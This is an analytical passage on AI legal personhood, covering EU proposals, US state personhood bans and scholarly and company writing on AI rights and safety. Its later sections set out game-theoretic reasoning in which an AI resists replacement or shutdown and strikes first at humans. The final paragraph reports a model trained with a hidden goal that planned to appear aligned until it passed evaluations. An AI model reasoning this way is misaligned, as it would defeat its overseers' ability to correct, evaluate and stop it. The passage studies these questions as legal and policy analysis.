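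RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), written by one of the signatories after a seminar at Utrecht University, raises a problem with Parliament's definition of autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out "independently of external control or influence". The signatory pointed out that the Game of Life, in which squares on a grid turn on and off according to a few simple rules, could be said to take decisions. But any machine that somebody had to build has been influenced from outside. A court applying the definition might therefore find that nearly every program was autonomous, or that none was. Another speaker at the seminar doubted whether the EU had the power to create a new kind of person in its members' civil law.

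Later in April 2018 the Commission published its strategy, which did not adopt the idea of electronic persons. Many scholars had publicly opposed the idea. The letter and the 2017 article by Bryson and her colleagues may have influenced the Commission, but it did not say so.

### What Europe did instead

In March 2018 the European Commission (2018) invited applications for an expert group on liability and new technologies. Law professors made up much of the group and helped write its report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies*, published in November 2019. The group concluded that the law did not need to give autonomous systems legal personality, because existing persons, human or corporate, are generally behind the risks these systems create, and lawmakers can fill any remaining gaps by placing new duties on those persons. It added that an electronic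 person would need assets of its own, or a judgment against it would be worthless.

Parliament came to the same view in October 2020. In a resolution on AI and civil liability, it stated that AI systems do not need legal personality, because the harm they do nearly always results from somebody building, deploying or interfering with them. In a resolution on intellectual property adopted the same day, it opposed legal personality for AI because it might discourage human creators. Abbott had argued that recognising machine inventors would encourage people to build inventive machines, so he and Parliament disagreed about whose incentives mattered most.

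The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not mention electronic persons. It places duties on providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and on deployers, who use them in their work. Regulators can fine providers and deployers, but not the AI systems themselves. If a bank uses an AI system to judge loan applications, for example, the provider must assess and document the system's risks, and the bank must assign competent people to oversee it.

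The Act mainly concerns preventing harm and leaves compensation largely to the revised Product Liability Directive and national law. In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive to help victims prove negligence in cases involving AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Europe has therefore dealt with only part of the problem that Parliament raised in 2017. A family whose child is injured by a defective robot now has a clearer claim against the maker, but someone who loses their savings through an AI agent's bad trade still depends on their own country's negligence and contract law.

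Officials elsewhere have shown some interest in the idea. In October 2017 Saudi Arabia announced at a technology conference that it had granted citizenship to a humanoid robot called Sophia, but the government has never released a document confirming this. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, considered the idea more seriously in its July 2025 discussion paper, *AI and the Law*. It described legal personality for AI as a "potentially radical" option that might become worth considering if autonomous systems cause harm for which nobody is liable. The Commission did not recommend any change, but it reopened the question that the EU's experts had closed in 2019.

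### Idaho and Utah

American legislators, by contrast, took up the subject in reaction to campaigns on behalf of animals and rivers. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) is the fullest account of the first two bans. Matthew Liebman, a law professor who runs a programme on justice for animals, strongly opposes these laws, but he quotes the hearings at length, so readers can judge much of the evidence for themselves.

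Tammy Nichols, a Republican, introduced the Idaho bill in February 2022. Her first version would have denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects", terms that include human beings and, arguably, companies. Within a week she had replaced it with a version that specified nonhuman animals and protected companies. The law took effect that July and denies personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements".

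Nichols told the Senate committee that the farming industry had brought her the issue because it feared that personhood for animals would interfere with its business. When colleagues asked whether anybody was causing such problems in Idaho, she said no and called the bill "proactive". She gave three examples from other states, all of which Liebman found misleading.

- **A tree in Georgia.** Nichols said that it had become a person and now owned a house. According to local legend, a nineteenth-century landowner deeded the tree to itself, along with the land within eight feet of it, but no court has ever ruled on its status.
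- **An orangutan in Florida.** Nichols said that there was an agreement that the animal would keep the personhood it had received abroad. An Argentine court had called the orangutan, Sandra, a nonhuman person, but an appeals court had set that part of the ruling aside, and Liebman found no such agreement.
- **A robot brothel in Texas.** Nichols said that its robots were about to receive workers' rights. A company had planned to open one in Houston, and the city banned it. Liebman found no sign that anybody had proposed rights for the robots, and the company had no reason to want employees it would have to pay.

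The brothel was her only example involving machines. In the Senate debate, James Patrick supported the bill by saying that he loved his tractor and his car, "but they don't count".

Utah's 2024 law began with a constituent's suggestion. The sponsor, Walt Brooks, at first thought it was silly that a law should need to define a person. He changed his mind after he looked up personhood on Google and decided that environmentalists were using it as a weapon. He cited a river in Brazil, an elephant in a New York zoo and the treatment of dairy cows. Six residents spoke against the bill at its first hearing, including a campaigner for the Great Salt Lake, which is drying up. The speakers Liebman quotes argued about lakes and animals, and hardly any of them mentioned AI.

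Utah's law is more detailed than Idaho's. Under it, a government body "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" eleven categories of things. AI is listed first, and the other categories include land, weather, plants and astronomical objects. Government bodies include courts, cities, state agencies and the legislature.

None of the supporters Liebman quotes from either state drew on legal scholarship. Their opponents sometimes argued better. In Idaho, Senator Michelle Stennett asked why the state should recognise companies as persons but exclude everything else that isn't human, and Nichols replied only that the bill would not affect companies. In Utah, a master's student explained to a Senate committee that being a legal person is different from being human. A senator later told the same committee that companies had received certain rights but not personhood,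 which is wrong under Utah's statutes.

### Do the bans make sense in theory?

Liebman's main finding is that both laws conflict with the two leading theories of legal personhood. On the orthodox theory, which is close to Gray's definition, anything with legal rights or duties is a legal person. Utah seems to have adopted this theory, since its law defines legal personhood as "the legal rights and obligations" of an individual or of another person. But Utah also requires people to give some animals food, water and shelter, and forbids torturing them. Liebman regards these protections as rights. If he is right, Utah's own laws already make these animals legal persons to a limited extent, even though the state has forbidden itself to recognise them as persons.

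The laws fit no better with the bundle theory of separate rights and duties. Liebman tries three ways of interpreting the bans under that theory.

1. The bans might forbid nonhumans to hold any part of the bundle. But Utah lets people set up trusts for their pets, and the pet then benefits from property, which is one of the parts.
2. They might forbid nonhumans to hold the whole bundle. This would rule out very little, because even a child is a legal person without having all of it.
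3. They might forbid nonhumans to hold enough of the bundle to count as persons. But neither law says how much is enough.

Liebman concludes that "person" has no stable meaning, and that legislators use the word to express their views about who matters. The first claim seems too strong. A simpler explanation is that the sponsors used "person" in its everyday sense of a human being, and added an exception for companies when somebody noticed the problem. Liebman considers this and replies that a list of who counts as a person does not explain why they count. That is a good criticism of a theory, but a statute can be applied without one.

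His argument is also much stronger for animals than for AI, because animals already have legal protections that conflict with the bans and AI systems have none. For AI, he relies on Linda Halsey's argument that Idaho's ban conflicts with the existence of companies run by AI. On Bayern's account there is no conflict, because the company is the legal person and the software only runs it.

The vague wording could still cause trouble. If a city in Utah required AI agents to keep a record of every purchase, someone who wanted to avoid the rule might argue that the city had given the agents a legal obligation and so recognised them as persons. A court would probably reject the argument, since one duty is not the whole set of "rights and obligations" that a person has. The city could also avoid the problem by placing the duty on whoever uses the agent. *Law-Following AI* proposes duties for AI agents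 without personhood, and if Utah's legislature adopted the proposal, it would be wise to say explicitly that the ban doesn't apply.

The bans would probably decide a real case, whatever their theoretical faults. Banteka found that American courts usually look for a statute, and a judge in Utah who was convinced that a machine was conscious would find one that bars it from legal personhood. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which had sued for the release of captive chimpanzees in New York, challenged the Utah law in January 2025, arguing in part that it interferes with the courts' powers. A trial judge dismissed the suit that May without ruling on whether the law is valid, because the dispute was not suitable for a court to decide.

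### Laws and bills about AI

Newer bills are more often about AI itself. North Dakota has not banned AI personhood, although SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* lists it with Idaho and Utah as a state that has. A 2023 North Dakota bill would have denied personhood to AI, animals, natural features and corporations, but legislators removed the prohibition before passing it. The law only defines "person" for interpreting other statutes.

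Tennessee passed a similar definition in April 2026, but aimed it specifically at machines. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) gives the sponsors' reasons: people had tried to run chatbots for public office, companies had appointed AI chief executives, and teenagers had killed themselves after becoming attached to AI companions. The original bill also defined "life" and "natural person". According to LegiList, the Senate cut it to one sentence, which excludes AI, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the meaning of "person" in the state's code. The law could keep a chatbot off the ballot if election law requires a candidate to be a person. It does not protect teenagers, because a company can offer a dangerous companion whether or not the law counts it as a person.

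In Oklahoma, Cody Maynard said AI should have no more rights than a hammer. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that his bill passed the state House 94 to 2 in March 2026 but stalled in the Senate. He has said he may bring some of his ideas back.

Ohio's bill, introduced in 2025, goes furthest. Its sponsor, Thad Claggett, wants to stop people from using "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a defence (Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025)). According to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025), the bill would bar AI systems from marrying, owning property, bearing liability or holding a leadership position in a business. The leadership ban would affect Bayern's companies, which Idaho's and Utah's laws seem to leave alone. It might invalidate an operating agreement that put a program in charge of an Ohio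 company, even if nobody had claimed that the program was a person.

Other legislators have copied Utah. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) found the same eleven categories and the same definitions in bills from Washington, South Carolina and Missouri. The Washington bill followed a vote in the city of Everett to give legal rights to the Snohomish River. Its sponsor called it a response to "a radical, anti-development agenda", and the bill included AI because Utah's list had.

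The most recent proposal comes from Kentucky, where Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat, announced a bill in September 2026 to confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability (James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

| State | What the law or bill does | Main target | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Bans personhood for AI, animals, nature and objects | Animals and nature | Law since 2022 |
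| North Dakota | Defines "person", with no ban | Originally all of these, and corporations | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Bans personhood for eleven categories | Animals and nature | Law since 2024 |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI and machines from "person" | AI | Law since April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Bans personhood for AI and objects | AI | Stalled in the Senate in 2026 |
| Ohio | Declares AI nonsentient and bans personhood | AI | In a House committee in April 2026 |
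| Missouri | One bill copies Utah's list, another declares AI nonsentient | Both | A second House committee approved one bill in April 2026 |
| Washington, South Carolina | Copy Utah's list | Nature, at least in Washington | Pending in mid-2026 |
| Kentucky | Says AI is neither a person nor a shield from criminal liability | AI | Proposed in September 2026 |

Party politics seems to matter less when a bill concerns only AI. Democrats cast 34 of the 39 votes against the earlier Idaho and Utah bills, but they may have opposed them largely because the bills also covered animals and nature. Tennessee's AI bill passed the state House by 93 votes to 2, and both that result and Oklahoma's required many Democratic votes.

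### Declaring that machines feel nothing

Ohio's bill and one of Missouri's also declare that AI systems are not sentient. When asked how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experiences, Claggett answered "imago dei", the doctrine that humans are made in God's image. Solum had thought that courts should give reasons that people of different religions could all accept as reasonable, and Claggett's answer would not meet that standard.

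A legislature can decide what legal consequences a machine's feelings would have, but not whether it has them. Like the Ohio bill, Solum started from the presumption that a computer is not conscious, but he allowed evidence to overturn it. Under the bill, no evidence of consciousness could make a difference in court, even if scientists one day agreed that a particular system could suffer.

Tony Rost, who runs the advocacy group The Harder Problem, makes a similar objection in The Regulatory Review. He suggests that such laws should expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a major scientific report should trigger a review. He also points to Britain, where a standing committee advises Parliament on which animals can feel. These suggestions are sensible, but Rost exaggerates when he writes that the laws close the question permanently. A later legislature can repeal any of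 them.

Rost also fears that the laws will discourage research, and compares them to a 1996 law that barred America's public health agency from using certain funds to promote gun control. That law did not forbid research on gun violence, but funding for such research fell by 96%. The comparison is weak, as Rost partly admits, because the 1996 law threatened the agency's own budget, while the AI bills do not affect research funding.

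### Would a ban keep companies responsible?

The most common reason for the newer bills is that companies should not be able to blame their software. Bryson and her colleagues had opposed electronic persons for much the same reason. The Tennessee sponsors cited no scholars when they announced their bill, and Maynard and Claggett presented the point as common sense, so legislators may well have reached it on their own.

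The bans add little protection at present, because American law already treats AI systems as property. If a company blamed its AI for some harm, a court would normally look to the company instead, since nobody can sue the AI. A Canadian tribunal needed no such ban to reject Air Canada's attempt to distance itself from its chatbot. The bans would be more useful if judges were later tempted to treat very capable agents as separate from the companies that run them.

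A company can also limit its liability without making its AI agent a person, by giving the agent and its risky work to a subsidiary with very little money. Maynard's bill would not have prevented this in Oklahoma, because the subsidiary is an ordinary company and the agent is its property. To protect victims, a legislature would have to make the parent company or the AI's developer liable, or require insurance, the first option on the European Parliament's list in 2017.

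## Documents from AI companies and safety researchers: rights, welfare and danger

Legislators drafted most of those bans without help from legal scholarship. AI companies have more at stake, because a company would lose its product if a court ruled that nobody could own it. Researchers at Google DeepMind have openly built on the work of legal theorists, while the documented origins of Anthropic's research on whether its models can suffer are in philosophy. Scholars worried about dangerous AI have made more use of the legal literature, and they disagree about whether giving machines rights would make people safer.

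### Ships, rivers and a theory from Google DeepMind

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, proposed asking which rights and responsibilities it would be useful to give an AI, instead of what an AI really is. They defined personhood as an "addressable bundle of obligations". Something is addressable if people can identify it, communicate with it and hold it to its obligations, as they can with a company that has a registered name and a headquarters. Society could give each kind of AI a different bundle. One AI might, for example, be able to sign contracts and face penalties but not vote.

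They say that their position resembles Kurki's bundle theory but allows more varied bundles, and they cite the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart on the rules that create legal statuses. They take the idea of splitting up a bundle from Edella Schlager and Elinor Ostrom's work on property, which showed that the rights of ownership can be held separately. For example, a villager might have the right to graze animals on a field but not to sell it.

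Leibo and colleagues left out Kurki's condition that a legal person must normally matter for its own sake, which rules out rivers. They use New Zealand's Whanganui River as a model for AI personhood. The law that made the river a legal person recognises it as an ancestor of the local Māori, who have a duty to care for it, and does not describe it as conscious. Leibo and colleagues imagine a family that for decades consults an AI trained on a dead matriarch's diaries and messages. Her great-grandchildren might come to feel a similar duty towards the AI.

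Leibo and colleagues model an AI's responsibilities on maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship. Shipowners are often abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so a claimant can sue the ship itself and have it sold. They apply this to an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it harmed somebody, a court could seize its money or "arrest" its software. Bayern had imagined a very similar self-supporting program in 2014, although the similarity alone does not show that they took the idea from him.

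The comparison to a ship works better for the program's money than for its software. A ship can be in only one port at a time and can be sold at auction, but a copy of a program that anyone can download has no resale value, and seizing it does not affect the other copies. A court could also order the company that rents out the servers to switch them off, without creating a new kind of legal person.

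Leibo and colleagues' broader premise is that a community makes something a person by treating it as one. This describes well how ships and companies acquired their status. But the Virginia court that held that a slave was not a person was also applying a status its community had conferred. The premise lets Leibo and colleagues say that calling the slave a person was a political demand for the law to change, but they can't say, as most of us would want to, that the judges had overlooked a fact about the people in front of them. Their theory would have the same trouble if an AI could suffer and its society found it convenient to ignore this.

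The paper presents its researchers' theory and does not commit Google to any policy.

### Welfare at Anthropic, and Suleyman's objection

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, went further in practice. In April 2025 it announced a research programme on model welfare, the question of whether an AI can be harmed and what its developer should do about it. The announcement referred to *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a 2024 report by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo, David Chalmers and others, and said that Anthropic had supported an early project behind it. The documented influence here therefore came from philosophers rather than legal scholars. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* argued that some AI systems might realistically be conscious or capable of robust agency in the near future, and that companies should start assessing their systems and preparing policies. Leibo and colleagues contrast their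 work with this report, which they see as mainly concerned with metaphysics and morality.

Anthropic has since let some models end abusive conversations, and in November 2025 it promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Naaman and Pasquale report in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness* (2026) that Anthropic has also banned users from abusing its models. The ban resembles Darling's proposed law against cruelty to robots, but it is a company's rule for its customers. It gives Claude no right under Stone's test, because only Anthropic can enforce it and Claude has no way to bring a complaint to court.

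Naaman and Pasquale see the debate about AI consciousness as a proxy for a larger argument about legal protection. They think scientists can measure more and more of what AI systems do, but somebody will always have to interpret whether the results amount to consciousness. This is a reason to distrust any single test. But evidence about animals needs interpretation too, and people have still improved the law on animal cruelty as the evidence about pain improved.

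Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude sets out the character and priorities that the company wants the model to have. Anthropic warns that the legal meaning of "constitution" can mislead, and the document does not give Claude rights that a court could enforce. It also compares Claude to an employee, while acknowledging that Claude cannot quit and is not paid. Wein compared machines with employees in 1992 to ask who should be liable for their mistakes, but Anthropic uses the comparison mainly to explain how Claude should behave at work. The constitution has no reference list, and the resemblance alone does not show that anyone at Anthropic had read Wein.

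Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft argued in an August 2025 essay that companies should build AI for people, not to be a person. He expected systems that merely seem conscious to lead people to campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. These are legal terms, but his argument is about psychology. His conclusion is close to that of Bryson and her colleagues, who had argued that nobody is obliged to build a machine with a claim to moral rights, though the similarity does not show that he drew on their work.

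His advice assumes that a company can control whether its product seems conscious. It can train a chatbot not to plead for its life. But people who had read a few sentences about a toy insect hesitated longer before hitting it, so a fluent assistant that denies having feelings may still strike some users as conscious.

### The danger that Solum set aside

Suleyman's other worry, which has become more common, is that rights would make it harder to switch off a dangerous machine. In 1992 Solum considered a version of this, which he called the "paranoid anthropocentric" argument. It held that AIs might be smarter than people and practically immortal, and so might take over if the law made them persons. He mentioned the film *Terminator 2*, but thought the old question of whether machines should replace human workers was a more realistic counterpart. The danger seemed remote to him, and he thought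 that if it were real, it would be a reason not to create such machines rather than a reason to deny them personhood.

This reply holds only if a machine's legal status makes no difference to how dangerous it is. But a machine that is safe while its owner can switch it off might become dangerous once it has its own money and a lawyer. The danger would then be a good reason to withhold rights from it.

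Solum's solution also requires somebody to stop people from building dangerous machines. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have signed a statement comparing the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, but their companies are still building more capable systems. Thousands of AI researchers surveyed in 2023 put the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster through loss of control at about 19%. Anyone who accepts a figure close to that needs to know what the law should do if people ignore Solum's advice.

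### A game that both sides lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026, first circulated in 2024), Salib, the law professor who denies that chatbots' answers are protected speech, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries because this would protect humans. They cite Solum among the writers who thought that AIs might come to have morally relevant capacities, but they advise against basing rights on whether AIs have such capacities because nobody can settle that question. Solum had raised their kind of argument in a footnote and set it aside, noting that if AIs were more productive when nobody owned them, there would be a utilitarian case for extending the Thirteenth Amendment to them.

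They have in mind an AI whose goals partly conflict with ours, that can predict what others will do, and that is roughly as capable as a human being. Such an AI could either win or lose a fight with humanity. They place systems like GPT-4 below this level because humans can turn them off. Today's agents can do far more than GPT-4, but the argument depends on whether people can still reliably control them.

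Under present law, such an AI would be its developer's property. If it shared 40% of the company's goals, the company would do better to replace it with one that shared 80%. The AI could work this out and would have a reason to resist. Since the police and the government would take the company's side, it would have a reason to disable them too. Humans could foresee this and would have a reason to strike first.

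Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side either attacks the other or leaves it alone. An attack is an attempt to permanently disable the other side, which for humans includes shutting down or retraining the AI.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

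If the humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by staying peaceful. If the humans stay peaceful, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. The AI therefore does better to attack whatever the humans do, and the same is true of the humans. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by staying peaceful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory.

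The payoffs reflect the assumptions that the winner of a conflict takes resources the loser would have used, that fighting destroys part of what there is to win, and that striking first is better than defending. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a different game, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

Punishment would not help, because an AI that already expects its owner to delete it has nothing more to lose from a fine. Chesterman had doubted for other reasons that punishing an AI would be worthwhile.

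A right not to be deleted would help only in some versions of the game. In one example, humans respect the right but still make the AI work mostly for them, which gives the AI 1,500 and the humans 3,500. The AI obeys because fighting would give it only 1,000. If a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no version of the right could satisfy both sides. The AI would need more than 1,000 to obey, and humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone, but there would be only 3,999 to divide.

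The AI would also find such a right hard to trust. Everything the right gives the AI is taken from humans, so the AI would expect them to abolish it when it became a burden. Oddly, the humans in the example are safe only while they exploit the AI, because it would gain by attacking them if they grew kinder and left it alone.

### Why contracts are supposed to help

Unlike a right not to be deleted, trade benefits both sides. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use for its own purposes. Without enforceable contracts, the humans could take the vaccine and withhold the computing time, and an AI that expected this would not design the vaccine. A court can remove this problem by making whoever breaks the contract compensate the other side.

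A contract in which the two sides promised not to destroy each other would be useless, because if either side broke it there might be no court left to hear the case. But a court can enforce a series of smaller contracts, each for a single vaccine. In the game, each exchange earns each side 3, and an attack ends all further trade. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained from a successful surprise attack. The AI also needs property rights, so that nobody can confiscate its earnings, and the right to sue for injuries, so that nobody can get a better price by threatening to destroy it.

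| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI trades** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Salib and Goldstein write that contract rights could make cooperation the "dominant strategy", which in game theory means the best choice whatever the other side does. Their own figures do not support this, because an AI that expects humans to attack still gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by trading. Contract rights make peace stable once both sides expect it, but war is also stable if both sides expect it.

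How much trust this takes depends on how much the trade is worth. If peaceful trade will bring each side 6,000 in total, the AI should trade only if it thinks the humans are at least 50% likely to be peaceful. If trade will bring 14,000, a 10% chance is enough. Legal rights might supply some of this trust by giving both sides a public rule to base their expectations on. Salib and Goldstein make a similar point when they drop the assumption that law constrains the players. But a state would not get this benefit if it announced AI rights while its generals prepared a first strike.

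Their model also leaves out the possibility that future gains count for less. They say that including it would only increase the number of exchanges needed, but this is not always true. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance after each exchange that trade will end, perhaps because a legislature repeals the AI's rights. The two sides can then expect about 1,000 exchanges, worth a total of 3,000 to each side, so an attack worth 5,000 is the better choice from the start. In their game, trade is the better choice only if the chance of it ending stays below 0.06% per exchange. This limit would be higher if each exchange were worth more, so the argument depends on how valuable trade is compared with what an attacker could seize.

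### Would an AI still need us?

For trade to be so valuable, people must still have something to sell. They could sell their land and minerals, but only once, so in the long run they would have to sell their work. Salib and Goldstein accept that AIs may eventually do every job better than people, but rely on comparative advantage, the principle that even a worker who is better at every task gains by leaving some tasks to others.

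Their example is a lawyer, Alice, who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Alice is faster, but doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she hires Betty. Similarly, an AI that wanted only to discover prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use its computing power to find primes instead of controlling a repair robot.

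This depends on what the AI is short of. If it is short of computer chips, it can employ people cheaply, because people do not need chips to live. If it is short of energy, it has to compare how much energy a technician and a robot use. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that if the robot uses less, the AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

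Comparative advantage shows that Alice does better by hiring Betty than by doing everything herself, but not that she does better by hiring Betty than by taking Betty's house. Alice would go to prison for taking the house, whereas the AI in this game is powerful enough to consider taking people's property. For trade to be the better choice, the AI would have to gain more from it than from everything it could do with the land, energy and raw materials that people use, and the theory does not guarantee this.

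There is evidence that trade makes peace more likely among humans. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Israelis given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. Indian cities with a long history of Hindu-Muslim trade also have less religious violence. But neither group in these studies could copy itself or manage without the other's food and water, so the results are weak evidence about a machine that could.

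They would not give AIs every right that people have. They take no firm position on voting, noting that foreign companies and immigrants can usually rely on their contracts without it. They oppose rights to reproduction, privacy and self-improvement, because a sudden gain in power could upset the balance that makes peace worthwhile. The restriction on self-improvement is hard to combine with their main proposal, since they expect an AI to buy computing power first.

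### Rights as a loss of control

Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, draw the opposite conclusion about safety. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. They argue that AI should be neither a natural person nor a juristic one. They trace the idea of juristic persons to Pope Innocent IV, who in about 1250 described monasteries as fictional persons with different rights from people because monasteries had no souls.

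On their account, natural personhood requires a unified stream of experience that lasts over time and includes real happiness and suffering. They think present neural networks are probably not conscious. Even if these networks were conscious, a system that works as a swarm of copies would have the wrong kind of consciousness, because there would be no single lasting subject to hold the rights.

Juristic personhood seems to them a more immediate danger. They report that Delaware is exploring a form of single-member company that an AI agent would run entirely. Hoel (2026), summarizing the argument in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, points out that American companies have gained many of the rights of people over the centuries, including the right to spend money on elections. An AI that ran a company could use all of these rights. It could then argue for more, which no ordinary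 company can do for itself, and people would be more inclined to listen because it would seem human.

Hoel writes that "AI rights inherently mean loss of control", because the purpose of rights is freedom from control. This claim is too general. Companies have rights, yet states still control much of what they do, and the same is true of children and their parents. An AI's right to enforce a contract for computing time would prevent the other party from cheating, but not the state from inspecting the computers.

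The slippery slope is a better argument, because something like it has happened with corporations, which gained further constitutional rights after the Supreme Court granted them equal protection. But corporations have never gained the vote in American state or federal elections, despite having plenty of money and good lawyers. Hoel's warning that copied AIs would outvote people therefore describes the most extreme outcome, and Salib and Goldstein's proposal does not require giving AIs the vote.

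An AI also does not quite inherit the rights of the company it runs, because it would lose its influence if the company replaced it. But in a company with no human members, nobody might be able to replace the AI, and its political donations would be just as effective whoever technically made them. LoPucki raised the same danger in 2018.

Hoel and Aguirre recommend that a natural person control every AI system, that governments keep a register of these systems, and that AIs record their decisions in a form people can read in court. They also want companies to use "qualiaphobic" networks, designed to have as little capacity for consciousness as possible. Denying rights to such a machine would wrong nobody. But designers would need to know which networks can be conscious, and scientists still disagree about that.

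This last recommendation would not solve Salib and Goldstein's problem, because a machine that feels nothing may still resist being switched off if it has a goal to pursue. The solution then depends on the first recommendation, human control. If people can keep control of an AI whose goals differ from theirs, they don't need to offer it rights in return for cooperation. If they can't, a law requiring control will not produce it, and will leave the AI no way to pursue its goals except by defying that control. Nobody yet knows how long control will last, and it may vary between systems.

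### An off-switch for a legal person

Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, deny that rights would hinder a shutdown. Their paper appeared in October, shortly before Hoel and Aguirre's, and they respond to earlier warnings from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Harari, the physicist Max Tegmark, and Suleyman. Their argument depends on the difference between natural and juristic persons, for which they cite Solum, Chopra and White, and Kurki.

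A state creates companies and can dissolve them, so it could also shut down an AI that had a company's rights. Switching off an AI would become a legal difficulty only if the law recognised the AI as a natural person, as it does a newborn child. Alexander and Simon do not think that any current AI qualifies, and they do not recommend building one that would. They call a ban a possible "plan A" and their own work "plan B".

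Their main step is to distinguish an off-switch from a kill-switch. They assume that an AI person would have a fundamental right to go on existing, comparable to the human right to life. Deleting it would violate that right, but suspending it would not, provided that somebody saved its weights and everything it had in memory at the time. Suspension would limit only its liberty, and the law regularly limits people's liberty for public safety, as when it quarantines someone with a dangerous infection or jails a suspect before trial. The state must protect human beings' rights to life and security, so a court could weigh these rights against the AI's liberty and allow the suspension, subject to a fair procedure.

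Suspension might even be easier on an AI than detention is on a human, because a prisoner experiences the imprisonment and loses those years of life, while a suspended program does not age. This argument is persuasive for a short pause, but less so if nobody ever switches the program on again. A system that stayed in storage for two hundred years because it kept failing its safety review would still exist, but it would have little reason to prefer that to not existing. A pause also would not preserve everything the system cared about. For example, an elderly man it had looked after for ten years could die before it was restored.

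The right to continued existence therefore needs further rules about who pays for the storage, how often somebody reviews the case and what the system has to show to be released. Alexander and Simon propose periodic or continual review by a trusted system, such as the non-agentic "Scientist AI" that Bengio wants to build. If an AI agent could do serious damage within minutes, the state would need to suspend it first and hold the hearing afterwards, as it can with some quarantines.

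Even if American courts would allow all this, the AI might not cooperate. In Salib and Goldstein's game, shutting an AI down counts as an attack, and rights that only protect it from deletion are too fragile to keep the peace. A reversible shutdown gives the AI less reason to resist, because missing 100 exchanges during a suspension lowers its payoff by 300, while a war could lower it by thousands. But an AI that suspects humans will never restart it has the same reason to resist as before.

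Alexander and Simon think that rights would help to create this trust. They write that security officers would rather bring in a cooperative suspect, who has rights, than defuse a minefield in a hailstorm, although the mines have none. They also doubt that a company's rights would be enough when the AI's survival is at stake, since the state could dissolve the company, and suggest that only natural personhood might protect the AI reliably. That would give the strongest legal status to the systems that people most need to be able to stop.

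Alexander and Simon try to limit this risk by requiring an AI to be morally trustworthy before a state recognises it. A system that no one could align with human morality would probably not qualify, so the law would treat it as an object that its owner could switch off. But it is hard to tell a trustworthy AI from one that is pretending. Salib and Goldstein describe an experiment in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude to have a hidden goal, and the model reasoned that it should appear aligned until it had passed all its evaluations. An AI that wanted legal protection would have a similar reason to behave well during the assessment. Alexander and Simon argue that a state cannot take personhood back from a natural person once it has recognised one, so an official who was deceived could order a suspension but could not reverse the original decision.
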